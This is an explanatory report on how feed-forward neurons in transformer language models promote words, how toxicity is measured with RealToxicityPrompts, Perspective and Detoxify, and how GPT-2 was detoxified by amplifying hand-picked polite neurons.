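# Finding and removing harmful words in the feed-forward neurons of language models

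## What a feed-forward layer does and how toxicity is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Models learn from very large collections of writing, much of it from the web, so they also learn insults, slurs and obscenities. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) found in *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* that five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, tended to produce something toxic within a hundred attempts even without a prompt.

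Some researchers look inside the network for the components that make harmful words more likely. Most of this work concerns individual neurons in the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a typical model's parameters. Many neurons appear to raise the probability of a recognisable group of words, and for some neurons those words are obscenities. If so, a developer could make a model less toxic without further training, by reducing the output of a few neurons or rewriting their weights. Judging whether this works requires knowing what a neuron adds to a prediction and how researchers measure toxicity.

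### From text to a prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model represents each token with an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2). Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current position, and the feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, then processes each position separately.

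Both parts add their outputs to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector that leaves the last layer is the starting embedding plus all the outputs added along the way. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

To get a prediction, the model multiplies the final vector x by an output matrix E, which has one row e_w for every token w. (Some models use the same matrix for the input embeddings; Qwen3-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, does so according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).) The dot product e_w·x, the sum of the products of matching entries, is the score of token w. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

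p(w) = exp(e_w·x) / Σ_u exp(e_u·x)

The numerator, exp(e_w·x), is the token's unnormalised probability. Most of what follows is about how one neuron changes it.

### A layer as a sum of neurons

The standard account of the feed-forward layer comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. The layer has two weight matrices. The first holds a key vector k_i for each neuron i, and the second holds a value vector v_i for the same neuron. When a residual-stream vector x arrives, the layer takes the dot product of x with each key, which is large when x points in the key's direction. A simple non-linear function f turns that number into the neuron's activation, m_i. The layer then multiplies each value vector by its neuron's activation and adds up the results:

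FFN(x) = Σ_i m_i v_i, with m_i = f(x·k_i)

The formula leaves out bias terms, which are constants that some models add regardless of the input. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). If the stream has length d, the two feed-forward matrices together hold 8d² weights and attention holds 4d², so feed-forward layers account for two-thirds of the parameters in the model's layers.

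The name "key-value memory" suggests that the key detects a pattern in the text and the value stores how to respond to it. Geva and colleagues tested whether keys detect patterns, using a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They drew 160 keys at random, found the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to identify what the passages had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the pattern was often a shared last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, it was more often a topic or a relation, such as television shows. This is decent evidence that keys respond to something a person can name, although the passages show only each neuron's strongest activations, and only one person judged each key.

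In the same experiments, a layer's prediction usually came from hundreds of neurons together rather than from a separate neuron for each word. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the word that the layer as a whole promoted most was not the top word of any single neuron in it.

What, then, does one neuron contribute? Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, isolated the effect by adding a single neuron's output to the residual stream and reading the result through E. The new vector is x + m_i v_i, and the unnormalised probability of token w becomes

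exp(e_w·(x + m_i v_i)) = exp(e_w·x) × exp(m_i e_w·v_i)

because the dot product distributes over the sum and the exponential turns the sum into a product. So the neuron multiplies the unnormalised probability of every token by its own factor, exp(m_i e_w·v_i).

The exponent is the product of the score e_w·v_i and the activation m_i. The score depends only on the weights, so it is fixed once training ends, and anyone with the weights can compute it for the whole vocabulary without running the model on any text. Sorting the vocabulary by this score gives the neuron's word list, a procedure known as vocabulary projection. Whether these lists mean anything is an empirical question. The activation is the same for every token in the vocabulary but changes with each input, and it scales the neuron's effect. Doubling it squares every factor. Reversing its sign inverts every factor so that, before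 normalisation, a word the neuron made seven times as likely becomes one-seventh as likely.

In the formula, a word's probability rises only if its factor is larger than the average factor across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its current probability. A factor above 1 is not always enough, because softmax divides by a total that also changes. The formula also describes only the direct effect. Later layers take the altered residual stream as input, so their outputs can change too, and many models rescale the vector along the way, a step called layer normalisation. Geva and colleagues left that step out of the derivation, then checked on real models that their findings hold when it is included.

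### Activations of either sign

For the function f, the model in the Wikipedia experiment used ReLU, which replaces any negative number with zero, so a neuron either adds its value vector or does nothing. GPT-2 uses GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU whose output dips slightly below zero but never below about −0.17. In both designs, a neuron adds its value vector in essentially one direction, so it makes sense to speak of the words it promotes.

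Most current open models have a different kind of feed-forward layer. Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed several gated designs, and the one called SwiGLU has since become standard: *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, Qwen 3, DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. Here a neuron has two input vectors in place of one key, a gate g_i and a linear input u_i, and its activation is a product:

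m_i = SiLU(g_i·x) × (u_i·x)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z)) resembles ReLU. It is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. The linear input that multiplies it has no lower bound. If the gate's dot product is 3, SiLU gives 2.86. A linear input of 0.7 then makes the activation 2, and one of −0.175 makes it −0.5. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) writes out the Qwen3 layer in this form and arrives at the same sum, Σ_i m_i v_i. The derivation above therefore also holds for gated models, except that m_i can now be strongly negative.

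Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the same gated neuron may add its value vector in one context and subtract it in another, and that flipping the signs of both u_i and v_i leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. It is therefore partly a convention which end of a gated neuron's word list counts as the "top", and a search for toxic neurons that inspects only the top can miss half of what a neuron does.

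Duan and colleagues give an example from Qwen3-0.6B-Base. One value vector in layer 20 has harmless tokens such as "adjacent" at the top of its list and obscenities at the bottom, so a negative activation would promote the obscenities. The list comes from the weights alone, so it doesn't show how often the neuron's activation is negative on ordinary text.

### An example with three words

As a small example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words and a residual stream with two entries. The text so far is "The new sculpture is a piece of", the residual stream is x = (1, 0.5), and one neuron has the value vector v = (−0.2, 1).

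| Word | e_w | e_w·x | e_w·v | Probability without the neuron | With m = 2 | With m = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| work | (1, 0) | 1.0 | −0.20 | 43% | 12% | 47% |
| art | (0.8, −0.2) | 0.7 | −0.36 | 32% | 7% | 38% |
| trash | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.00 | 26% | 81% | 16% |

Without the neuron, the unnormalised probabilities are exp(1.0) = 2.72 for "work", exp(0.7) = 2.01 for "art" and exp(0.5) = 1.65 for "trash". They add up to 6.38, so the probability of "trash" is 1.65 / 6.38, or 26%. An activation of 2 multiplies the value for "trash" by exp(2 × 1) = 7.39, raising it to 12.18. It also multiplies the value for "work" by exp(−0.4) = 0.67 and the value for "art" by exp(−0.72) = 0.49. The total is then 14.98, and the probability of "trash" rises to 81%. An activation of −0.5 multiplies the value for "trash" by 0.61 and slightly raises the other two, so the probability of "trash" falls to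 16%.

The last two columns differ only in the neuron's activation. The weights are the same in both, and so is the neuron's word list, with "trash" at the top. A ReLU or GeLU neuron could never produce the final column.

The table also shows the effect of ablation, which removes the neuron by setting its activation to zero. With the neuron ablated, the probability of "trash" is 26%. This is much lower than at an activation of 2 but higher than at −0.5, so ablation can make the insult more likely. The probability stays well above zero because the rest of the residual stream also supports the word.

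### Prompts that draw out toxic text

People care about what a model writes, which word probabilities at one position measure only indirectly. The usual test has the model continue a fixed set of prompts, and an automatic classifier scores the continuations for toxicity.

The prompts nearly always come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored each for toxicity, and kept 25,000 from each quarter of the scale because toxic sentences are rare. They then split each of the 100,000 sentences in half and used the first half as a prompt, about 12 tokens long on average. They scored about 22,000 of these prompts as toxic and 77,000 as non-toxic.

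For 1,225 prompts, each of the five original models produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of these prompts were already toxic. Others were innocent but ended in an opening quotation mark or in the first words of a stock phrase, such as "full of". The "challenge set" of about 1,200 prompts in most studies of toxic neurons comes from this collection (Duan and colleagues use 1,199). Scores on it measure how a model behaves on prompts that tend to elicit abuse, not how often it produces toxic text in everyday use.

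### The scorers

Gehman and colleagues scored their text with the Perspective API, an online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a short text a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion, and researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5. To check the scores against human judgment, three of the dataset's creators rated 100 human-written web documents and 100 passages by GPT-2. Their ratings had a correlation with Perspective's scores of 0.83 on the web documents but only 0.65 on the GPT-2 passages, which are the kind of text this report is about.

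Researchers disagree about what a score of 0.5 means. Gehman and colleagues treated the scores as probabilities because Jigsaw calibrates them. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a survey of 241 papers that use or study the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object that the calibration assumes half of all comments are toxic. That seems a fair objection to reading a score as a real-world frequency, but it matters less for comparing a model before and after an edit with the same scorer.

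Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without an announcement. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and found that the number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text had not changed. They also rescored the published outputs of 37 models in HELM, a large public benchmark, and 24 places in the toxicity ranking changed. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd. Perspective scores from 2020 and 2023 are therefore on different scales, and a new method compared with a baseline score copied from an older paper may look better only because the scorer has become more lenient.

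The Perspective service is still running in October 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day and offers no help with migration. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers can still consult the old scale. But this archive can't be used to score new text, so from January nobody will be able to compare a newly edited model's output with Perspective results from earlier years.

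The most common open alternative is Detoxify, a set of three classifiers that Laura Hanu built at the company Unitary. They were trained on comments that people had rated for three public competitions run by Jigsaw, so their scores reflect much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Unlike Perspective, Detoxify runs on a researcher's own computer, where its weights stay fixed. A paper still has to say which version it used, because the copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face give different results from the Detoxify library, according to the model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*. Both Perspective and Detoxify have known biases, including a tendency to give high scores to text that contains certain words, whatever the intent behind them.

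### Averages, shares and worst cases

Two papers can use the same prompts and scorer and still report toxicity figures that can't be compared. One common figure is the mean score over all continuations, and another is the share of continuations that score above 0.5. If a model's ten continuations all score 0.45, its mean is 0.45 and its toxic share is zero. If a second model writes six continuations that score 0.05 and four that score 0.95, its mean is lower, at 0.41, but its toxic share is 40%. The choice of measure therefore determines which model ranks as less toxic, though most readers would probably prefer the first model's output.

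Gehman and colleagues used two further measures, both based on the most toxic of 25 continuations sampled for each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scores 0.5 or more. For the smallest GPT-2, the two measures were 0.51 and 0.48 on non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 0.88 on toxic prompts. A toxicity probability of 0.48 is possible even when toxic continuations are rare. If every prompt carried the same risk, about one toxic continuation in 39 would be enough to produce it.

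Duan and colleagues instead took the mean Detoxify score of the first ten generated tokens on the challenge set. The unedited Qwen3-8B-base model scored 0.452. This doesn't show that Qwen3 is less toxic than GPT-2, which scored 0.75, because the prompts, the scorer, the length of the continuations and the measure all differ. Because 0.452 is a mean score, it also doesn't mean that 45% of Qwen3's continuations were toxic.

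### Checking for damage

A model that answers every prompt with a row of commas would get an excellent toxicity score. Papers on editing neurons therefore also report perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, commonly a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText. One runs the model over the text, takes the logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token, averages these, and exponentiates the negative:

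perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σ_j log p(x_j | x_1 … x_{j−1}))

where t is the number of tokens and x_j is the token at position j. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Unedited Qwen3-8B-base has 10.60 on WikiText in the measurements of Duan and colleagues. If an edit raised a model's perplexity from 10 to 11, the typical probability of the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean) would have dropped from 10% to about 9.1%.

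Perplexity can be compared safely only between versions of one model on the same text. Models split text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Perplexity is also an average, so an edit can ruin a narrow ability and barely change the score. For that reason, Duan and colleagues also measure how repetitive the model's own writing is and how closely its text on a subject resembles a Wikipedia article on it.

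## Reading the words a neuron promotes

Vocabulary projection, which produces a neuron's word list from the weights alone, takes four steps:

1. Take the value vector v of one neuron from the second weight matrix of a feed-forward layer.
2. Multiply it by the output matrix E. The product E·v holds one score for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Sort the vocabulary by score.
4. Read the top of the list, commonly the first 30 tokens, and look for a theme.

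In the smallest GPT-2, this takes about 39 million multiplications, one for each entry of E, which a laptop can do in a moment. One GPT-2 neuron that Geva and colleagues examined in 2022 has "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi" near the top of its list. Another has "kg", "percent", "yards" and "pounds". If the list consists of insults, vocabulary projection classifies the neuron as toxic, although other tests may give a different result.

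The same multiplication works on the residual stream. A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist described this in a 2020 blog post and called it the logit lens. It gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped its remaining layers. Each layer can change which words rank highest, for example from "cow, cat, dog" to "dog, cat, goat". Geva and colleagues tested a 24-layer GPT-2 on 10,000 examples and found that in 34% of them, the word the model finally predicted did not rank first until the last layer.

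### Comparing real neurons with random vectors

Geva and colleagues had graduate students in language processing look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of 120 value vectors from the 12-layer GPT-2 and 160 from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, ten from each layer. A pattern had to cover at least four tokens. It could be semantic (such as mammals), syntactic (such as past-tense verbs) or, in the Wikipedia model only, a group of names. Because people easily find patterns even in word lists that have none, the students did the same for ten random vectors whose entries had the same mean and spread as the real ones, and for the outputs of whole feed-forward layers.

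| Vector projected | GPT-2: top tokens linked to a concept | Wikipedia model: top tokens linked to a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | 37% | 55.1% |
| Random vector | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole-layer output | 46% | 39.4% |
| Whole-layer output, without common function words and punctuation | 11.8% | 19.7% |

These are shares of tokens, not of neurons. In GPT-2, about 11 of a typical neuron's 30 top tokens belonged to a recognisable group. The gap between real and random vectors is wider than it appears in the first two rows. In the Wikipedia model, all the patterns in the random lists were groups of names, which make up a large part of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, semantic patterns covered 24.9% of the tokens in the real lists and 4% in the random ones.

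The students probably missed some themes too, because they saw the tokens without context and many were rare words, fragments or words with several meanings. One published example from the Wikipedia model includes "front", "ahead", "rear", "fore", "aft" and "posterior", and the annotator marked 24 of its 30 words as positions or directions. The annotator did not mark "hind", which the accompanying dictionary note described as a spotted fish.

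Each list took an average of 8.5 minutes to read. At that pace, one person would need more than 5,000 hours to read the lists of all 36,864 neurons in the smallest GPT-2, so a full search for toxic neurons needs a program to pick out candidates.

Whole-layer outputs score well in the table mainly because function words and punctuation account for most of their patterns. Without these, the share in GPT-2 falls to 11.8%, compared with 36.7% for single neurons counted the same way. A layer's output is a sum over hundreds of active neurons, and the top words of that sum usually have no common theme. This is a good reason to look for toxic words neuron by neuron, though a readable neuron may have only a small effect on its layer's output.

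Projection also leaves out layer normalisation, which in GPT-2 subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The division can't change the order of the words, but the other two operations can. Geva and colleagues projected every GPT-2 value vector with and without layer normalisation and compared the top 30 tokens. On average, 64.5% of the tokens that appeared on either list appeared on both, which corresponds to roughly 23 or 24 shared tokens out of 30. Lists from real and random vectors shared almost none. A neuron's theme should therefore usually survive normalisation. Classifying a neuron as toxic when its top 30 contains a certain number of obscenities is less reliable, because about a fifth of the list can change.

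### How a word reaches the top

The neurons in a feed-forward layer could put a word first by raising its score or by lowering the scores of other words. To find out which happens, Geva and colleagues ran 2,000 Wikipedia sentences through the Wikipedia model and the 24-layer GPT-2. They looked at events where a layer moved a word into first place and it stayed there until the end, and at events where the word in first place dropped down the ranking. For each event, they took the layer's ten strongest neurons, measured by activation size times value vector length, and computed the score m_i e_w·v_i that each gave the word.

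| Model and event | Highest of the ten scores | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, word takes first place | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, word loses first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| Wikipedia model, word takes first place | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| Wikipedia model, word loses first place | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

Ignoring layer normalisation, a score of 8.5 multiplies a word's unnormalised probability by about 4,900. Together, the ten strongest GPT-2 neurons add about 13 to the score of a word rising to first place and about 1 to the score of a word falling in rank. The falling word loses its place because another word gains more. Geva and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting words.

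The evidence for this is stronger for GPT-2 than for the Wikipedia model, where the mean scores are near zero in both events and only the highest and lowest scores differ. There are exceptions in the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of the Wikipedia model, where some neurons push the leading word down hard. Most of these extreme scores come from under 2% of the neurons, which are active mainly on very short inputs or when the next token is obvious.

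A more serious limitation is that the experiment covers only the ten strongest neurons, which are 0.24% of a GPT-2 layer and typically account for about 5% of its total output, by the same measure of strength. The other 4,086 each do very little, but thousands of small negative scores could add up to a large one, so the experiment doesn't rule out suppression spread across them.

If an obscenity ranks first because a few neurons push it there, weakening those neurons should remove much of the push. Strengthening neurons that promote other words would also lower the obscenity's probability after softmax, even though its own score stayed the same. On this evidence, looking for neurons that suppress obscenities seems less promising. But neither model was trained to avoid offensive language, and a model with such training may work differently.

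### When the neuron fires, and with which sign

The word list comes from the value vector alone, while the key vector determines when the neuron fires, so a neuron with a list of offensive words does little harm if it rarely fires.

The list of words a component promotes can leave out much of what it does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a component that has words about war in its vocabulary projection but fires on sentences about business and finance. Someone who saw only the list would expect it to fire on military history. Together, the list and the sentences suggest that the component helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

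They measured this gap in 2,560 neurons from Meta's 2024 model Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron, GPT-4o mini wrote a description from the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in the projection. A second model then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that did not. The description passed if the first five activated the neuron more strongly on average than the other five. Descriptions based on the word lists passed 71.2% of the time, compared with 85.6% for those based on texts that strongly activated the neuron. An uninformative description would pass about half the time, so the word lists give some information about when a neuron fires, but not a great deal.

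In the reverse test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a component, let the model write, and had a judge model use the description to pick out the resulting text from three candidates. Here the word lists usually did better than the example texts, but on components from the feed-forward layers of the base version of Llama-3.1 8B the two methods scored 48.2% and 49.6%, a difference within the margin of error. These components were directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal vectors into simpler parts. For feed-forward components in general, even the better methods reached only 45–50%, against 33% for guessing.

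A comparison by hand of 100 such directions in Gemma-2 2B, a 2024 model from Google, found that the two kinds of description were similar in 41% of cases and unrelated in 13%. In the rest, either the concept in the word list was broader than the one in the texts, or the two covered different aspects. The comparison used only descriptions that had passed both tests, so it probably overstates how well they agree in general. Part of the case for word lists is that they take less computation to produce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated that, for all the feed-forward components in Gemma-2 2B, projection needs about 140 times less computation than collecting activating texts from even a small sample.

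A few prompts are also not enough to classify a neuron as permanently active or inactive. In *Sharing Matters* (2024), Wang, Haddow and colleagues recorded which neurons in the multilingual model BLOOMZ-7B were active on factual questions in ten languages. Fewer than 10% of the neurons that were inactive on every language version of a question stayed inactive across all the questions.

The list also doesn't show the sign of the neuron's activation, and a negative activation reverses the order of the list. This matters even in GPT-2, where negative activations are small, because Geva and colleagues found that neurons with negative activations sometimes ranked among the ten strongest in a layer. It therefore makes sense to read both ends of the list for GPT-2 as well as for gated models. Experiments that deliberately reverse activations are discussed later, along with the limits of silencing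 toxic neurons.

### Neurons with several themes, or none

Many neurons have no obvious theme, and others have more than one. In the 2022 annotations, the average was 1.1 concepts per neuron in GPT-2 and 1.5 in the Wikipedia model. Mixed neurons complicate detoxification because turning off a neuron that promotes both obscenities and medical terms, for example, affects both.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, propose a statistical sign of a neuron with a single theme. They treat the scores in E·v as a distribution and compute its kurtosis:

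Kurt = average over all tokens w of ((z_w − μ) / σ)⁴

Here z_w is the score of token w, μ is the mean score and σ is the standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The fourth power makes outliers count heavily. In a vocabulary of 50,000, thirty tokens that score ten standard deviations above the mean would add about 6 to the kurtosis. High kurtosis therefore means the neuron acts strongly on a few tokens and hardly at all on the rest.

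A test of kurtosis compared neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median single-concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. Kurtosis is therefore useful for deciding which word lists to read first. But it doesn't distinguish obscene themes from polite ones, and half of the single-concept neurons in Llama-2-7B fell below the 90th percentile of the random ones.

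Their method, ROTATE, uses the same measure to split a mixed neuron into parts. It starts from the value vector v and searches for a nearby vector c that maximises

λ log(1 + Kurt(E·c)) − (1 − cos(v, c))

The first term rewards a sharply focused word list. The second penalises c for pointing away from v, since the search could otherwise drift to a focused direction unrelated to the neuron. The constant λ balances the two terms. After finding one such direction, called a vocabulary channel, the method masks the tokens that stand out most in it and searches again, 50 times per vector.

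A simpler approach is to read the top tokens in the list, then treat the next ones down as the neuron's second theme. Avrahamy and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2 2B and found that it did no better than chance at describing what activates a neuron. The themes in a mixed neuron evidently do not appear one after another in the list.

They also removed single channels from value vectors in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, then inserted each altered vector into a prompt that leads the model to describe the vector's content. Tokens from the removed channel became 87–90% less frequent, while tokens from other channels became 14–24% more frequent on average, with wide variation. The experiment used a random sample of neurons rather than toxic ones, and it measured the model's descriptions of the vectors rather than its ordinary writing. If the result also held for toxic neurons and ordinary writing,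 a developer could remove the obscenities from a neuron and keep the medical terms.

### Early layers

Projection captures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. Near the end of the model, this is a reasonable approximation of the neuron's total effect. But dozens of later components can respond to a vector added in an early layer, so a word's rank on the list may be only weakly related to that effect.

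Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that projection was worst in early layers at describing a component's effect on the output, and improved with depth. Their alternative is to amplify the component, run the model on 32 short passages, and record which tokens' scores change most. This includes the effects of later layers but requires running the model. Projection didn't improve overall when they replaced E with the input embedding matrix, which might seem to suit early layers better. Descriptions based on that matrix scored slightly lower in all three models tested, although the differences were within the margin of error.

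The 2026 results are less clear-cut. Avrahamy and colleagues tracked kurtosis during the training of OLMo-2 7B and found that it rose early and concentrated in the middle and final layers, which fits the view that early neurons don't represent output words. ROTATE also beat chance by the most in middle and late layers. But in Gemma-2 2B, its descriptions of what activates a neuron passed in 46% of cases in layer 4 and 47% in layer 18, against 17% and 24% by chance. Gemma-2 uses one matrix for both input and output, so its residual stream starts out as token vectors from E, which may explain why an early layer was readable. For a model with two separate matrices, a list of obscene words in an early layer is weak evidence until someone has amplified or removed the neuron and checked the output.

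### Words split into pieces

A vocabulary projection ranks tokens, and many words are split into several tokens. One of the GPT-2 lists that Geva and colleagues published contains "transparency", "humility" and "modesty" along with "parency" and "iquette", the ends of "transparency" and presumably "etiquette". Another consists almost entirely of "thank" and "thanks" with different capitals and spacing, so a list of 30 tokens can contain only a handful of different words.

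Some slurs are rare, and rare words are the most likely to be split into pieces. If a model splits a slur, no neuron's list can contain the whole word. The list for a neuron that helps produce the slur may include only the first piece, which could be a harmless syllable that begins many other words. An automatic search for banned words would miss that neuron, and so would most human readers.

Models nevertheless put split words back together internally. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took ordinary words that Llama2-7B normally reads as one token and split them, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then compared the residual stream at the last piece with the input embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary. They used input embeddings because they wanted to know which word the model had just read, not which it would predict next. By layer 15, the closest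 match was the original word in more than 80% of cases.

Feed-forward layers do much of the recovery of whole words from split ones. When Kaplan and colleagues introduced typing errors into words, which also splits them, the output of at least one feed-forward layer matched the intended word 70% of the time. The match usually appeared a few layers before the word became visible in the residual stream. They then split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the feed-forward outputs that matched the full word, which were found in about 5% of layers. The share of words recovered fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random feed-forward outputs made almost no difference.

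The loss also affected how well the model could use a word. When asked for the capitals of countries whose names had been split, the model was right 88% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 74% when random feed-forward outputs were missing, and to 41% when the missing outputs were those carrying the country's name.

The logit lens can't be used for words that have no token of their own, because there is no embedding to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues instead took the vector at the last piece of the word, inserted it into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from the best layers, this worked for 64% of words, but for 22.6% it failed at every layer. So the model often represents a whole word in a single vector even though its vocabulary has no entry for that word, and feed-forward layers appear to help add the word to the vector. The experiments tested the outputs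 of whole layers, so they don't show how many neurons such a word depends on.

The same work suggests a way to include split words in vocabulary projection. Kaplan and colleagues added the recovered vectors as new rows in Llama2-7B's input and output matrices, then trained a small adjustment to these rows with the rest of the model frozen. The modified model predicted the next token of Wikipedia text with 51.9% accuracy, compared with 52.2% for the original. Their aim was to represent texts with fewer tokens, but adding a row to E for a split slur would also let vocabulary projection rank that slur like any other token.

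## Amplifying polite neurons and subtracting toxic ones

Two early experiments used neurons' word lists to make GPT-2 medium, the 24-layer version of GPT-2, less toxic without retraining it. In 2022, Geva and colleagues amplified ten neurons with polite word lists. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues instead looked for neurons with toxic word lists and subtracted those neurons' value vectors from the residual stream.

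### Ten polite neurons

Geva and colleagues had found that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting words. They reasoned that, if this is right, promoting harmless words should leave less probability for harmful ones.

GPT-2 medium has 98,304 feed-forward neurons, far too many to read the token list for each one. The researchers therefore searched the top 30 tokens of every list for words such as "safe", "thank" and "peace", and picked ten neurons with coherent lists that promoted different kinds of polite language. This took less than five minutes, and they did not try to improve on their first choice.

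All ten neurons are in layers 14 to 23. Two promote words of thanks. Others promote "respectful", "honorable" and "decent"; "peaceful", "stable" and "calm"; or words of obligation such as "should" and "ought". A few are less obviously polite. The neuron whose top word is "safe" also promotes "course" and "cart", and the one in layer 23 promotes "free", "fit" and "legal".

The intervention fixed each of these neurons' activations at 3, whatever the text. Activations in GPT-2 are usually close to zero. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that 87% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium have a negative average activation on toxic prompts, and GeLU keeps negative activations small. Fixing a neuron's activation at 3 is therefore nearly the same as adding 3v_i to the residual stream at every token. According to the formula for a neuron's direct effect, this makes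 a word with a score e_w·v_i of 1 about 20 times (exp(3)) as likely before normalisation.

The added vector never changes, so a developer could also make the edit permanent. In a model with bias terms, they could do this by adding 3v_i to the bias of the layer's output and deleting the neuron.

### Comparison with a word filter and self-debiasing

The test used 20-token continuations of the 1,225 challenge prompts. Perspective scored each continuation on six attributes, and a score above 0.5 counted as positive.

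Geva and colleagues compared their method with two others that also leave the model's weights unchanged. The first, a word filter, gives zero probability to any token that would complete a banned word. Gehman and colleagues had used such a filter in 2020 with a public list of profanities and slurs. The second, self-debiasing, was published by Schick and colleagues in 2021. It adds to the prompt a passage that encourages a toxic answer, checks which words become more likely, and makes those words less likely in the answer to the original prompt.

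| GPT-2 medium, 2022 | Toxicity | Severe toxicity | Sexually explicit | Threat | Profanity | Identity attack | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.5% | 49.2% | 34.1% | 16.4% | 52.5% | 16.8% | 21.7 |
| Ten neurons picked by hand | 30.8% | 24.8% | 20.4% | 6.0% | 27.9% | 8.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten neurons picked by toxicity grade | 52.7% | 44.0% | 33.2% | 13.3% | 47.6% | 15.3% | 23.8 |
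| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 26.4% | 21.7% | 7.8% | 32.0% | 8.4% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | 32.4% | 21.9% | 16.3% | 32.3% | 14.7% | not given |

The ten hand-picked neurons cut the share of toxic continuations by almost half, from 58.5% to 30.8%. Self-debiasing lowered it to 37.2% and the word filter to 46.9%.

The filter's weakness is clearest for threats, which it reduced only from 16.4% to 16.3%. A sentence such as "I know where you live" contains no word that a filter could reasonably ban. Turning up the polite neurons reduced threats to 6.0%, so the edit must have done more than replace swear words. The filter did nearly as well as the edit on sexually explicit text, which depends more on particular words. Gehman and colleagues had also found filtering weak. On the smallest GPT-2, it lowered expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts only from 0.75 to 0.68.

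Amplifying the polite neurons also harmed ordinary prediction the most. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from 4.6% to 4.0%. With self-debiasing it fell to 4.2%. Geva and colleagues describe the increase in perplexity as relatively small, which is probably fair for neurons found in a five-minute search. But they tested each method at only one strength. Stronger self-debiasing or weaker amplification might have changed the ranking, so the table doesn't show which method removes more toxicity for the same harm to prediction.

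To pick neurons by toxicity grade, Geva and colleagues joined each neuron's top 30 tokens into one text and had Perspective score it. They then drew ten at random from the neurons that scored below 0.1. Turning these up reduced toxic continuations only to 52.7%. A low toxicity score evidently doesn't mean that a neuron promotes polite words. The neuron that promotes "kg", "yards" and "pounds", for example, would presumably also score below 0.1.

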